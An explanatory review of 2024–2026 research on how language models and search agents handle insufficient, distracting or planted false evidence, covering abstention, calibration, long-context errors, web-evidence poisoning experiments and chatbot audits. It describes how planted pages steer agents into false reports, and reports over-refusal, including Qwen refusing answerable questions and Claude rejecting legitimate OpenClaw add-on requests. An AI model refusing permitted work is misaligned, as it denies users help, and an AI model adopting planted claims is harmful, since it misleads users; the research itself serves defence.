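A page can be relevant to a question without answering it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more precise test, which is whether the documents contain enough information to support a plausible answer. If the question is what country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because it could mean Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. A false page can also be sufficient, because the answer it supports does not have to be true.

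Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label questions by whether the documents provided could answer them. Its labels were 93% accurate on 115 items that people had also labelled. In Musique, a standard test set of questions that require several facts, the documents were insufficient for 55% of the items.

With documents, three commercial models from 2024 abstained less often:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
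|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this is desirable, since a model should stop abstaining once it has the answer. But all the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any context at all may raise a model's confidence, but they did not test this explanation. They also did not test long inputs, since they cut every context to 6,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), or a few thousand words.

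When the documents were insufficient, the models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, sometimes by combining a partial clue with what they already knew. Abstaining on all such questions would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain, which increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%.

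Fine-tuning was less successful. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to reply "I don't know" to a fifth of its training questions, chosen from those with insufficient documents. After training, it abstained less often on Musique, and its wrong answers rose from 27% to 36%.

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on groups of Wikipedia pages that did not contain the answer. The model gave a false answer 54.3% of the time, even though the prompt specified what to write when the answer was missing. Adding up to eight worked examples to the prompt did not significantly help.

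### Unhelpful passages can also cause too much doubt

Models can also abstain when they should answer, a fault known as over-refusal. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* Without documents, Qwen2.5 7B never refused a question it could answer from memory. With ten unhelpful passages, it refused 36% of those questions. When one of the ten passages contained the answer, it refused none.

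Despite the extra refusals, Qwen's answers were less accurate when it had only unhelpful passages. Of the questions it answered, it got 41% right without documents and 17% right with ten unhelpful passages. When one of the ten passages was good, it got 86% right. The researchers chose unhelpful passages that resembled the question, so these were closer to near misses than to random text.

This is compatible with the drop in abstention that Joren and colleagues found. Their figures combine questions the documents could answer with questions they could not. The models also had different abstention rates without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on most questions, while Qwen2.5 7B abstained on only 3%, so Qwen's rate had little room to fall.

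Zhou and colleagues also measured confidence, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that always stated 50% would score 0.25. The researchers describe the models as strongly overconfident when every passage was unhelpful, but they base this on how often 16 repeated answers agreed. When the models stated their confidence as a number, the Brier score was better with ten unhelpful passages than with no documents, for all four prompts in both English and Chinese.

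These scores leave out refusals, so the models may have refused the questions on which they would have been most overconfident. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unhelpful text always inflates stated confidence. It also shows that changing how confidence is measured can reverse a conclusion.

The number of passages made little difference to calibration as long as one of them contained the answer. Adding ten unhelpful passages to the first ten changed the Brier score based on repeated answers from 0.026 to 0.028 in English and from 0.078 to 0.075 in Chinese.

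### More pages and longer inputs

Accuracy can stop improving when a model receives far more text. Wang and colleagues varied the number of whole Wikipedia pages they gave Gemini 1.5 Pro for questions from Natural Questions. Going from 100 pages to 200 raised the share of questions with a relevant page in the input from 82% to 87%, but accuracy fell from 57.2% to 56.9%. Accuracy also peaked at 100 pages on two other test sets. The differences are small, but the extra pages must have caused about as many errors as they prevented.

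An early explanation for errors with long inputs was the position of the useful text. According to Wang and colleagues, *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and others, mainly found that models used information well near the start or end of the input and poorly in the middle. For Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), researchers hid a sentence at 11 different positions in a long text and asked 18 newer models about it, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. On this simple task, position made no notable difference, but accuracy still fell as the text grew longer.

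Chroma also distinguished irrelevant text from distractors, which are on topic but do not answer the question. In one test, the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the correct answer, hidden in the input, was to write every week. One distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer in a confident tone. However, the researchers did not ask the models how confident they were. Chroma also sells a retrieval database, so it benefits if developers send models less text.

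Longer input can cause errors even when the added text contains nothing to distract a model. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the information needed for a task at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24%. Performance also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers blocked the model from processing the filler.

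The effect varied between commercial models. When blank filler was added, GPT-4o's score on school maths problems fell by 7 to 9 points, while a Gemini model's score rose by 6 to 9.

One of their examples shows that length does not always lead to false certainty. They gave a model the statements x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. It correctly answered 146. When they inserted 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x2 was 100, but then wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

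### Invented answers at 200,000 tokens

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest study of invented answers, covering 35 open-weight models and 172 billion tokens of text. A program created the documents by filling templates with facts from a database, so the researchers knew in advance what the documents contained. Some questions asked about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was invented.

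The table shows how often, in per cent, ten of the models invented an answer. Each figure is for the temperature (the randomness in a model's choice of words) at which that model invented answers least often.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.4 | 7.4 | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.6 | 7.2 | not tested |
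| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0 | 32.2 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.7 | 53.9 | not tested |

Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the fabrication rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths and fell for seven. Several of the seven were weak models that also became worse at finding facts. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they did at 32,000, though the difference for Qwen3 4B was less than a percentage point.

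Even the best model at 200,000 tokens invented answers to more than 10% of these questions. But five of the seven models that did best at 32,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000 because they could not accept inputs that long. The longer inputs also contained more documents, so the results don't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of documents.

The choice of model mattered more than context length. At 32,000 tokens, the rate of invented answers ranged from 1.2% to 78.3% across models. Models that were good at finding facts could still invent answers. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air both found about 90% of the facts in a document, but when asked about missing information, Llama invented answers to 50% of the questions and GLM to 3%.

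Roig did not measure stated confidence. The study counts an invented answer the same way whether the model presents it as fact or states only 20% confidence in it, though these are different mistakes. The study also comes from Kamiwaza AI, a company with a commercial interest in how businesses use AI with their documents, and it includes no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google's Gemini family.

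### Newer models and single pieces of evidence

Two frontier models from 2026 had a different problem when they weighed scientific evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduced EDB-Bio, a test built from published biological data. Each item contains a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a cancer cell line, and up to 16 results from other experiments. The model states the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis. By design, half of the hypotheses have such support.

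Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell true hypotheses from false ones fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by always answering 50%, mainly because their probabilities were too low. Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, by which they mean too little confidence that a hypothesis is true. A model that gives a hypothesis a 10% chance is underconfident in this sense, even though it is quite sure the hypothesis is false. Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true improved their calibration somewhat, so part of the problem may have been a reasonable but wrong guess about how often such hypotheses are true.

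The models also overreacted to individual results. In the bridge example, each report multiplies the odds by some factor. Igoe and colleagues calculated the logarithm of the factor implied by each change in a model's stated probability, then compared these logarithms with how often the hypotheses were supported. The slope of this comparison, β, is 1 if the changes are the right size and less than 1 if they are too large. With a β of 0.5, a model that moved from 50% to 80% should on average have moved only to 67%.

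Every model, including the two frontier models, had a β below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for Qwen3 30B without reasoning, which means its changes were about eight times too large on the logarithmic scale. So a model can give a hypothesis too low a probability overall and still change that probability too much in response to one result.

Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3 30B to do better by rewarding accurate probabilities. For a stated probability p, the reward is 1 − (p − θ)², where θ is 1 if the direct test supports the hypothesis and 0 if it does not. If the true chance is q, the average penalty is:

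q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The average penalty is smallest when p equals q, so the model scores best by stating the true chance. If the true chance is 70%, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 90%. Scoring rules with this property are called strictly proper.

The version trained to state a probability without reasoning first had a β of 0.89, close to the ideal. Another version, trained with a different proper scoring rule to output a number directly, had the best Brier score (0.177) but a β of only 0.41, so good forecasts overall did not guarantee a sensible response to each new result. When the researchers trained this second version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept a sensible range of probabilities but lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were likelier. Even the sensible range may depend on the test, since half of the hypotheses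 were true in every area.

### Whether long context causes overconfidence

EDB-Bio uses short summaries, so it cannot show how a long input affects these models' confidence. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that added context raises confidence. The experiment gave a model the same partial reasoning with or without additional context, then asked it to state its confidence. On average, confidence was higher with the additional context. Because the reasoning was identical, a better argument cannot explain the increase.

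Confidence can also fall as context grows. Agents accumulate text as they work through a task, and in *Last Step Matters* (2026) their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. They were still far too confident, since they succeeded only 31% of the time, but their expected calibration error (ECE) dropped from 0.46 to 0.34. Agents also learn about the task as they work, which could explain the fall in confidence even if length by itself raises it.

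There is strong evidence that longer inputs make many models less accurate, at least for models released up to 2025. If a model's confidence does not fall with its accuracy, it becomes more overconfident, and the results with counterfactual passages show that this can happen. The evidence that irrelevant text raises stated confidence is weaker, because the small models in *NOVA* and those that Zhou and colleagues tested gave conflicting results. It is still a conjecture that length alone makes models overconfident. A good test would start with one gold passage and add either blank space, irrelevant text of the same length, or the same irrelevant text split into many short passages. It would record accuracy and stated confidence each time.

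## Search agents that choose their own sources

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers or a retrieval system chose the documents. A search agent writes its own queries and chooses which pages to open. A deep-research agent may do this dozens of times before it writes a long report with citations. An agent can therefore look for a second source when a page seems unreliable. But what it reads early on also influences its later searches, so one false page can affect more than one answer.

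### How one page can affect a whole report

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 34 studies, divides an agent's work into four stages: retrieving sources, planning, integrating the evidence and writing the report. The stages form a loop because the agent plans each new search from what it has already read.

Suppose a user asks an agent for a route through a town, and the first page it opens wrongly states that the town's bridge is closed for repairs. The agent records the closure as a fact and searches for when the repairs will end. That search returns pages about repairs, perhaps to another bridge or in another year, which seem to confirm the first page. The agent then reports a reopening date without having checked whether the bridge was closed.

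It could have caught the error at several points:

| Step | How the error spreads | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing results | The agent opens only the page that seems to answer the question | Open a different kind of source as well |
| Taking notes | The claim enters the notes without its source | Record who made the claim and on what evidence |
| Planning the next search | New queries take the claim for granted | Search for evidence against it |
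| Deciding to stop | The agent already has something that looks like an answer | Ask whether anything independent supports it |
| Writing the report | The claim appears several times, with a citation | Trace each important claim to its original source |

Luo and colleagues point out that the last check, comparing a report with its citations, can confirm that the two agree but not that the cited page is right.

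*FORGE* (2026) studies the planning step. In its experiments, false documents that an agent read early steered its later subtasks, and the contamination then reached the report. Repeating the user's original question whenever the agent took notes or planned new subtasks cut the contamination rate from 38.5% to 18.3% in a test with ten queries, according to Luo and colleagues. The false document stays among the agent's evidence, though, so the agent may still repeat its claims.

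*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that agents that searched more tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.77 between number of searches and accuracy. The least accurate agent, built on gpt-oss-120b, searched the most, using about 32 turns per question. Weak agents may search more because they are struggling, so the correlation doesn't mean that extra searches cause errors. Agents that repeated themselves more also tended to be less accurate, and a repeated query is unlikely to bring up an independent source to check a claim against.

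### One false page at the top of the results

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) measured how a single false page affects search agents in a small artificial web. GPT-5 wrote 15,476 articles for 77 invented websites, 43% of which were unreliable by design. The researchers removed questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, leaving 587. An agent saw ten results per search, could open any article, and had up to 100 rounds. The researchers warned it in the prompt that some sources were unreliable and told it to compare several where possible.

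Each agent answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with one change, a plausible false article at the top of the results from its first search. All the correct articles remained available.

| Model | Accuracy, normal search | Accuracy, one false article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

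Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition, so they reveal nothing about the false article.

The agents barely searched more when the false article was present. GPT-5 averaged 6.61 searches and page visits per question with it and 6.45 without it. The agents' stated confidence also stayed high. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law, which four articles gave as $2.5 million. GPT-4o opened the false article, stopped there, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs GPT-5 gave the false figure even after reading five or six articles, including correct ones.

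People using the same search tool answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions correctly in the normal condition and 93% with the false article. These scores may be slightly high because each question appeared in both conditions and people may have remembered some answers, but the questions were clearly answerable. A bigger limitation is that all six models came from OpenAI and the newest dates from 2025.

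### A direct falsehood against indirect records

*DRNOISE* (2026) gives agents a harder job, in which no true document states the answer. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The agent has to combine directories, certificate entries and delivery records. Two separate chains of records lead to the same supplier, Brindle Components. In the second condition, the researchers leave all the true records in place and add a short trade review stating that another supplier met both requirements.

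The table shows averages over three runs. The last column covers only the tasks that a model solved without the false document.

| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Solved tasks switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
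| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The four capable models lost between 66 and 88 percentage points of accuracy. The software around the model made some difference. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell 48 points, from 70% to 22%, in MiroFlow, a separate framework for research agents. This is weak evidence that MiroFlow is safer, because the figure comes from a single run and MiroFlow had a different search budget.

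In the Synthetic Web, the agents searched about as much as before, but in DRNOISE, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches, down from 7.1. It found at least one true record in every task, but the share of tasks in which it found a complete chain fell from 45% to 16%.

A calculation in the paper shows how much damage early stopping can do. Suppose an agent has seen the false answer and needs m more steps to find the records that refute it. Before each step, it stops with probability s. If it gives the false answer whenever it stops early, and never gives it after finding the refutation, its chance of being wrong is:

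1 − (1 − s)^m

An agent that needs five more steps and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one is wrong 67% of the time, even though it reasons perfectly about everything it finds. Giving it a bigger search budget would not help once it has stopped.

The researchers then varied the instructions and the evidence for GPT-5.4, using one run that started from 12 correct answers out of 100:

| Change | Correct answers with the false document present |
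|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify the evidence | 28 |
| Instructions to check summaries against records (two versions) | 67 and 64 |
| One chain of records replaced by a report that states the right answer | 63 |
| All the true records supplied directly, with no searching | 91 |

Much of the failure came from not collecting all the records, since GPT-5.4 could usually reject the false claim once it had them. But in two of the three runs the researchers examined closely, the agent gave the false answer after its searches had already returned records refuting it. The more specific instructions worked far better than the general one, but the people who wrote them knew what form the falsehood would take.

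It is usually reasonable to believe a trade publication about a supplier, and the test is designed to exploit this, with the false claim much easier to find than the truth. But the agents also believed much weaker sources. When the false claim appeared as a hedged post on an anonymous forum, GPT-5.4 still switched to it in 54% of the tasks it had solved, compared with 84% for the trade review. It switched about as often (83%) when the claim was presented as an official audit.

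### False conclusions in full research reports

Deep-research agents write long reports, which are harder to score than short answers because a false claim may be one of many. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, built a system called MisKnow-Agent to test these agents. For each of 100 research tasks, it produced a false conclusion and documents supporting it. Five models with web access then checked every document, and the system kept only those that all five judged misleading. A report counted as a failure if it endorsed the false conclusion, but not if it merely mentioned it.

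The researchers ran two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. Without planted documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one planted document, 54.7% of reports endorsed it on average. The rate was only slightly higher with more documents, at 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five.

All three models had been among the five checkers, so they adopted claims from documents they had themselves judged misleading. The same gap between recognising a weak source and discounting it appears here in a much longer task. But the checkers' perfect record overstates their skill, because the system rewrote or discarded any document that one of them failed to flag.

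The adoption rate is the product of two other rates:

share of reports that adopt the conclusion = share of runs that retrieve a planted document × share of those runs that adopt it

With Intern-S1-Pro, DeerFlow retrieved a planted document in 94% of runs and adopted its conclusion in 80.9% of those, or 76% of all runs. WebThinker retrieved one in 72% of runs and adopted its conclusion in 76.4% of those, or 55% of all runs. Most of the difference between the two agents therefore came from how often they retrieved a planted document, whereas with Qwen3.5-397B it came almost entirely from how often they adopted the conclusion after retrieving one.

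The timing of the false documents mattered most. The adoption rate was 40.5% when they appeared in the first search results, 44.2% when they became available during later searches, and 85.5% when they arrived in the last results before writing. An early page can steer later searches, but those searches can also find better pages to replace it. After the last results, the agent has no more searches in which to find a better page. However, when Zhu and colleagues read some of WebThinker's logs, they found early false claims reappearing in later drafts.

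A document's position in the list of results hardly mattered, with rates of 66.2% at the front and 64.5% at the back. Shah and Ozgur suspected that agents trust the top result because of its rank, but they tested only that position. Their false article might have done nearly as much harm lower in the list.

The apparent source had a moderate effect. Documents from prestigious institutions succeeded 61.0% of the time and those from obscure ones 46.2%. Documents written like research papers did better (61.0%) than those written like social media posts (37.5%). Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial product, showed a larger gap between institutions, with rates of 54% for prestigious ones and 8% for obscure ones. But the researchers could not add pages to its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. Models sometimes give extra weight to material from the user, which may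 have raised the 54% rate.

Zhu and colleagues also tried two checks in DeerFlow. Before the research, they told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or several independent sources supported it. After the research, a second agent running on the same model searched for evidence on each important claim and corrected the report.

| Check | Reports endorsing the false conclusion (range over three models) |
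|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Before research | 37–57% |
| After research | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both checks gave the lowest rate of false conclusions for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B. For Intern-S1-Pro, the rate was slightly higher with both checks (62%) than with either one alone (57% and 58%). One likely reason is that the second agent searched the same collection, found the planted documents again and took them as confirmation. These rates don't measure whether the checks also removed sound conclusions.

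### Several kinds of source with one origin

An agent that looks for a second source still has to judge whether it is independent of the first. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested this with 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service, then counted how often the agent recommended it. The average recommendation rate across 13 models was 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

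When the planted pages looked like different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target 39% of the time with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a page from the same source had almost no effect. So the model discounted obvious repetition but treated a variety of source types as a sign that the sources were independent.

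Three sources of different kinds would be good evidence if they were independent, and a reader who saw only those pages might have made the same mistake. The mistake is harder to excuse when the pages show how they are connected. In another condition, a review cited an official-looking page and a forum post cited both, so all the support visibly came from one page. The 13 models recommended the target 37.2% of the time on average, more than when three pages agreed without citing each other (24.8%) or when there was only an official-looking page (14.2%). The official-looking page may account for part of the increase, but the chain of citations did not make the models more cautious.

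The most resistant models did not search the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.3 searches per request and often noted that some results might be coordinated. DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches and recommended the target 9.1% of the time.

Claude was so cautious that, in a separate test with no planted pages, it gave no useful answer to any of ten requests about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. In eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons altogether. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well, but when planted pages agreed on an add-on that did not exist, it recommended installing it every time. Neither model showed here that it could tell real add-ons from fake ones. Claude did not reject legitimate products in two smaller tests with other software, so this overcaution may be limited to OpenClaw.

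### True evidence for the wrong question

A page can also mislead an agent when everything on it is true. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to name the official winner of the Oscar for Best Picture. The agent finds a page that correctly names the film first announced as the winner, and wrongly gives that film as its answer. A fact-check or credibility score would not have removed the page.

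Researchers took 100 questions from each of four test sets and changed a detail in each question so that its answer changed. They then added pages that correctly answered the altered questions, and asked the agents the original ones. Across the 12 combinations of three models and four test sets, accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The largest drop was 17.3 points, for Tongyi DeepResearch on the xbench test set, from 69.3% to 52.0%. Gemini 3 Flash lost 3.3 points on the same questions. It opened one of the added pages in 2 of 100 runs, while Tongyi did so in 74.

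An agent can identify that a page gives the wrong kind of figure and still be misled by it. In one example, the correct answer was a compound's identification number in a chemical database, but an added page gave a molecular weight instead. Tongyi identified the figure as a weight, then searched for a compound with that weight and returned that compound's identification number. This number was neither the correct answer nor the figure on the added page, so checking the final answer for the planted figure would not have revealed that the page caused the error.

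Late evidence had more influence, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Tongyi gave the neighbouring answer 9% of the time when the page appeared early in the search and 15% when it appeared late.

Accurate pages about a neighbouring question can also be useful clues. On another test set, BrowseComp-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 43.0% to 52.3% with the added pages. Filtering them all out would have lost this gain, so it makes more sense to check which question each page answers. When Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it, the share of answers to the neighbouring question fell from 20.7% to 14.3%, but accuracy with the added pages rose by less than two points.

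### Whether planted pages overstate the risk

All these experiments guarantee that the planted pages reach the agent, which a real forger would have to achieve. Chen and colleagues assume that the planted pages always appear in the first search, and Shah and Ozgur put theirs at the top. Real search engines rank many bad pages low, and misinformation was rare in the Google results that Cattan and colleagues collected. If an agent came across a suitable false page in one research run out of a hundred and adopted its claim 55% of the time, about one report in 180 would contain the error.

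Rates could be much higher than that average on some topics, because people plant pages on topics where they stand to gain. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a television investigation in March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker and spread fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker.

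Another objection is that agents with many sources should be able to outweigh one bad page. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment, *Breadcrumbing* (2026), in which follow-up searches and cross-checking often diluted the influence of a single planted page. In their own 3,520 simulated research runs, pages optimised to promote a product had almost no effect. The lower adoption of early pages in Zhu and colleagues' tests is also consistent with dilution.

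Dilution works less well when false pages support one another. In the *Breadcrumbing* experiment, planted material succeeded much more often when it appeared in the results of every search and was consistent throughout. Luo and colleagues also found that pages that influenced an agent's criteria for comparing products got the product they promoted ranked first in 16% to 28% of reports. Further searching did not correct this, because the agent was now using the wrong criteria. In DRNOISE, one document was enough to mislead the agent, because it tended to stop searching before the true records could outweigh that document.

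Bi and colleagues' results suggest that a search agent may avoid a false claim simply because it found enough good pages to dilute it, and may repeat the next one if it finds too few. The researchers asked ten agents for product recommendations, and varied how well supported a false claim appeared while keeping the number of planted pages fixed. Agents that searched for themselves recommended the fake brand less often than models given all the text at once, but they were not consistently better at recognising the evidence as bad. They recognised it less well when it seemed to have independent support. Telling agents to be cautious made them check more, but those that had already accepted a fake brand rarely dropped it after checking.

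How often this happens in commercial products is unknown. Of the 34 studies in Luo and colleagues' survey, 19 used simulated or offline collections, and none followed planted pages through to the final report of a commercial deep-research product. Such a test would require putting false pages where real users might find them.

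## What audits of public chatbots found

Journalists, broadcasters and companies have tested ChatGPT, Gemini and other public chatbots on the live web. In most of these audits, somebody had published the weak pages to win votes or sell goods, so the results are more realistic than those from tests with planted pages. The results are also harder to interpret, because an auditor sees the question, the answer and its links, but not what else the chatbot's search returned.

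Many audits also add together faults with different causes. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the town's bridge is open:

- It may choose a poor source, such as a spoof article that it repeats as news.
- It may misreport a good source, for instance by linking to the council's notice but giving the wrong reopening date.
- It may invent a citation, such as a link to a council notice that does not exist.

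Only the choice of a poor source is directly about scepticism. A chatbot that weighed its sources perfectly could still misreport a good one, and an invented link has no source to weigh. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. They reported that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. The other failures must have come from bias or poor sources, but the 90% figure does not show how many came from each.

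### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain posted a false article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. The article ranked him first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that does not exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, though it may have been slower to pick up the page.

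Hardly anyone had ever searched for this topic, so the chatbots probably had no better page to prefer. They could still have detected that the author had ranked himself first on his own website. In the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain also mentions a study of requests for the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's blog post ranking that company first.

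The answers later changed. Google's AI Overview replied that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and ChatGPT, when questioned further, traced the claim to a single misleading or humorous source. The companies may have corrected the earlier answers, or the chatbots may have been able to check the claim against articles about the hoax.

The coverage may also have strengthened the hoax for a while. When Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival ranking with herself in first place, a chatbot still named Germain. He suspects this was because his BBC article and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even though the BBC article called it untrue. The corrections also did not cover similar hoaxes. During the interview, the host searched for the best traffic police at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview presented Germain's made-up officers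 as real.

In May 2026, Google amended its spam policy to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google said the change clarified rules it already enforced.

In 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched, one advised a user to add glue to pizza cheese so that it would not slide off. The advice apparently came from an old joke on Reddit. A system could have rejected it using general knowledge alone, but general knowledge does not contradict a reporter's claim to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs.

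Fictional pages can also mislead people outside of chatbot tests. In *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, Elliott (2026) describes how a real company's fictional website and Google's AI answers made him think he had missed something major in his reporting. The phone numbers listed online for a multinational oil storage company were those of a Houston baklava caterer and a Dallas-area taxi service.

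### Campaign sites that look like local news

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots rely on partisan sites that pose as local newspapers. Its analysts published the results in Politico on September 25, 2026. They chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers from seven chatbots. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site.

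The percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 answers, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. With so few answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the gap between ChatGPT and Grok probably is not.

The analysts drew their questions from the sites' own recent stories, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI成政治宣傳新管道「粉紅肉渣」網站漸增*, a Taiwanese news report. The 48.2% therefore applies to topics a partisan site has already covered, a small part of what voters might ask.

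Citing a partisan site is not necessarily a mistake, either. In *'Pink Slime' Sites Outnumber Daily Newspapers on the Web*, a 2024 TechNewsWorld article on NewsGuard's earlier counts of such sites, journalism professor Dan Kennedy objected that the company stretches the category to include outlets that report reliably but have some undisclosed partisan funding.

The lack of warnings is stronger evidence of a problem. About 81 answers cited a partisan site, and only one identified it as partisan. Even if the others were accurate, their readers had no reason to suspect that a campaign group had chosen which facts to publish. NewsGuard benefits from this finding because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

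Reporters at the American broadcaster NPR found the same kind of failure in October. For *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), they asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT ranked the Democrat Sean McCann first for having the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Huo, who reported the story, found that Google's products avoided promoting such sites. NPR gave examples rather than a failure rate, so its report can't be used to confirm NewsGuard's percentages.

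A chatbot that read only the cited article might have been unable to notice the problem. The Beacon's name and layout suggest a local paper, and the article may have described McCann's plan accurately. The site covered nobody else, which was the clue, but a reader can see that only by looking at its other pages.

### Propaganda that other sources contradict

Chatbots did better with false stories from foreign governments. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard on 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China or Iran, or by groups aligned with them. They wrote one neutral and one leading question about each, and in mid-July put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

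An answer counted as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed the claim or its sourcing accurately, and reached the right conclusion. By this strict standard, the chatbots succeeded about three quarters of the time. NPR also compared them with four search engines, counting a search as a failure if every relevant result on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search engines did, but the AI summaries above search results did so more often.

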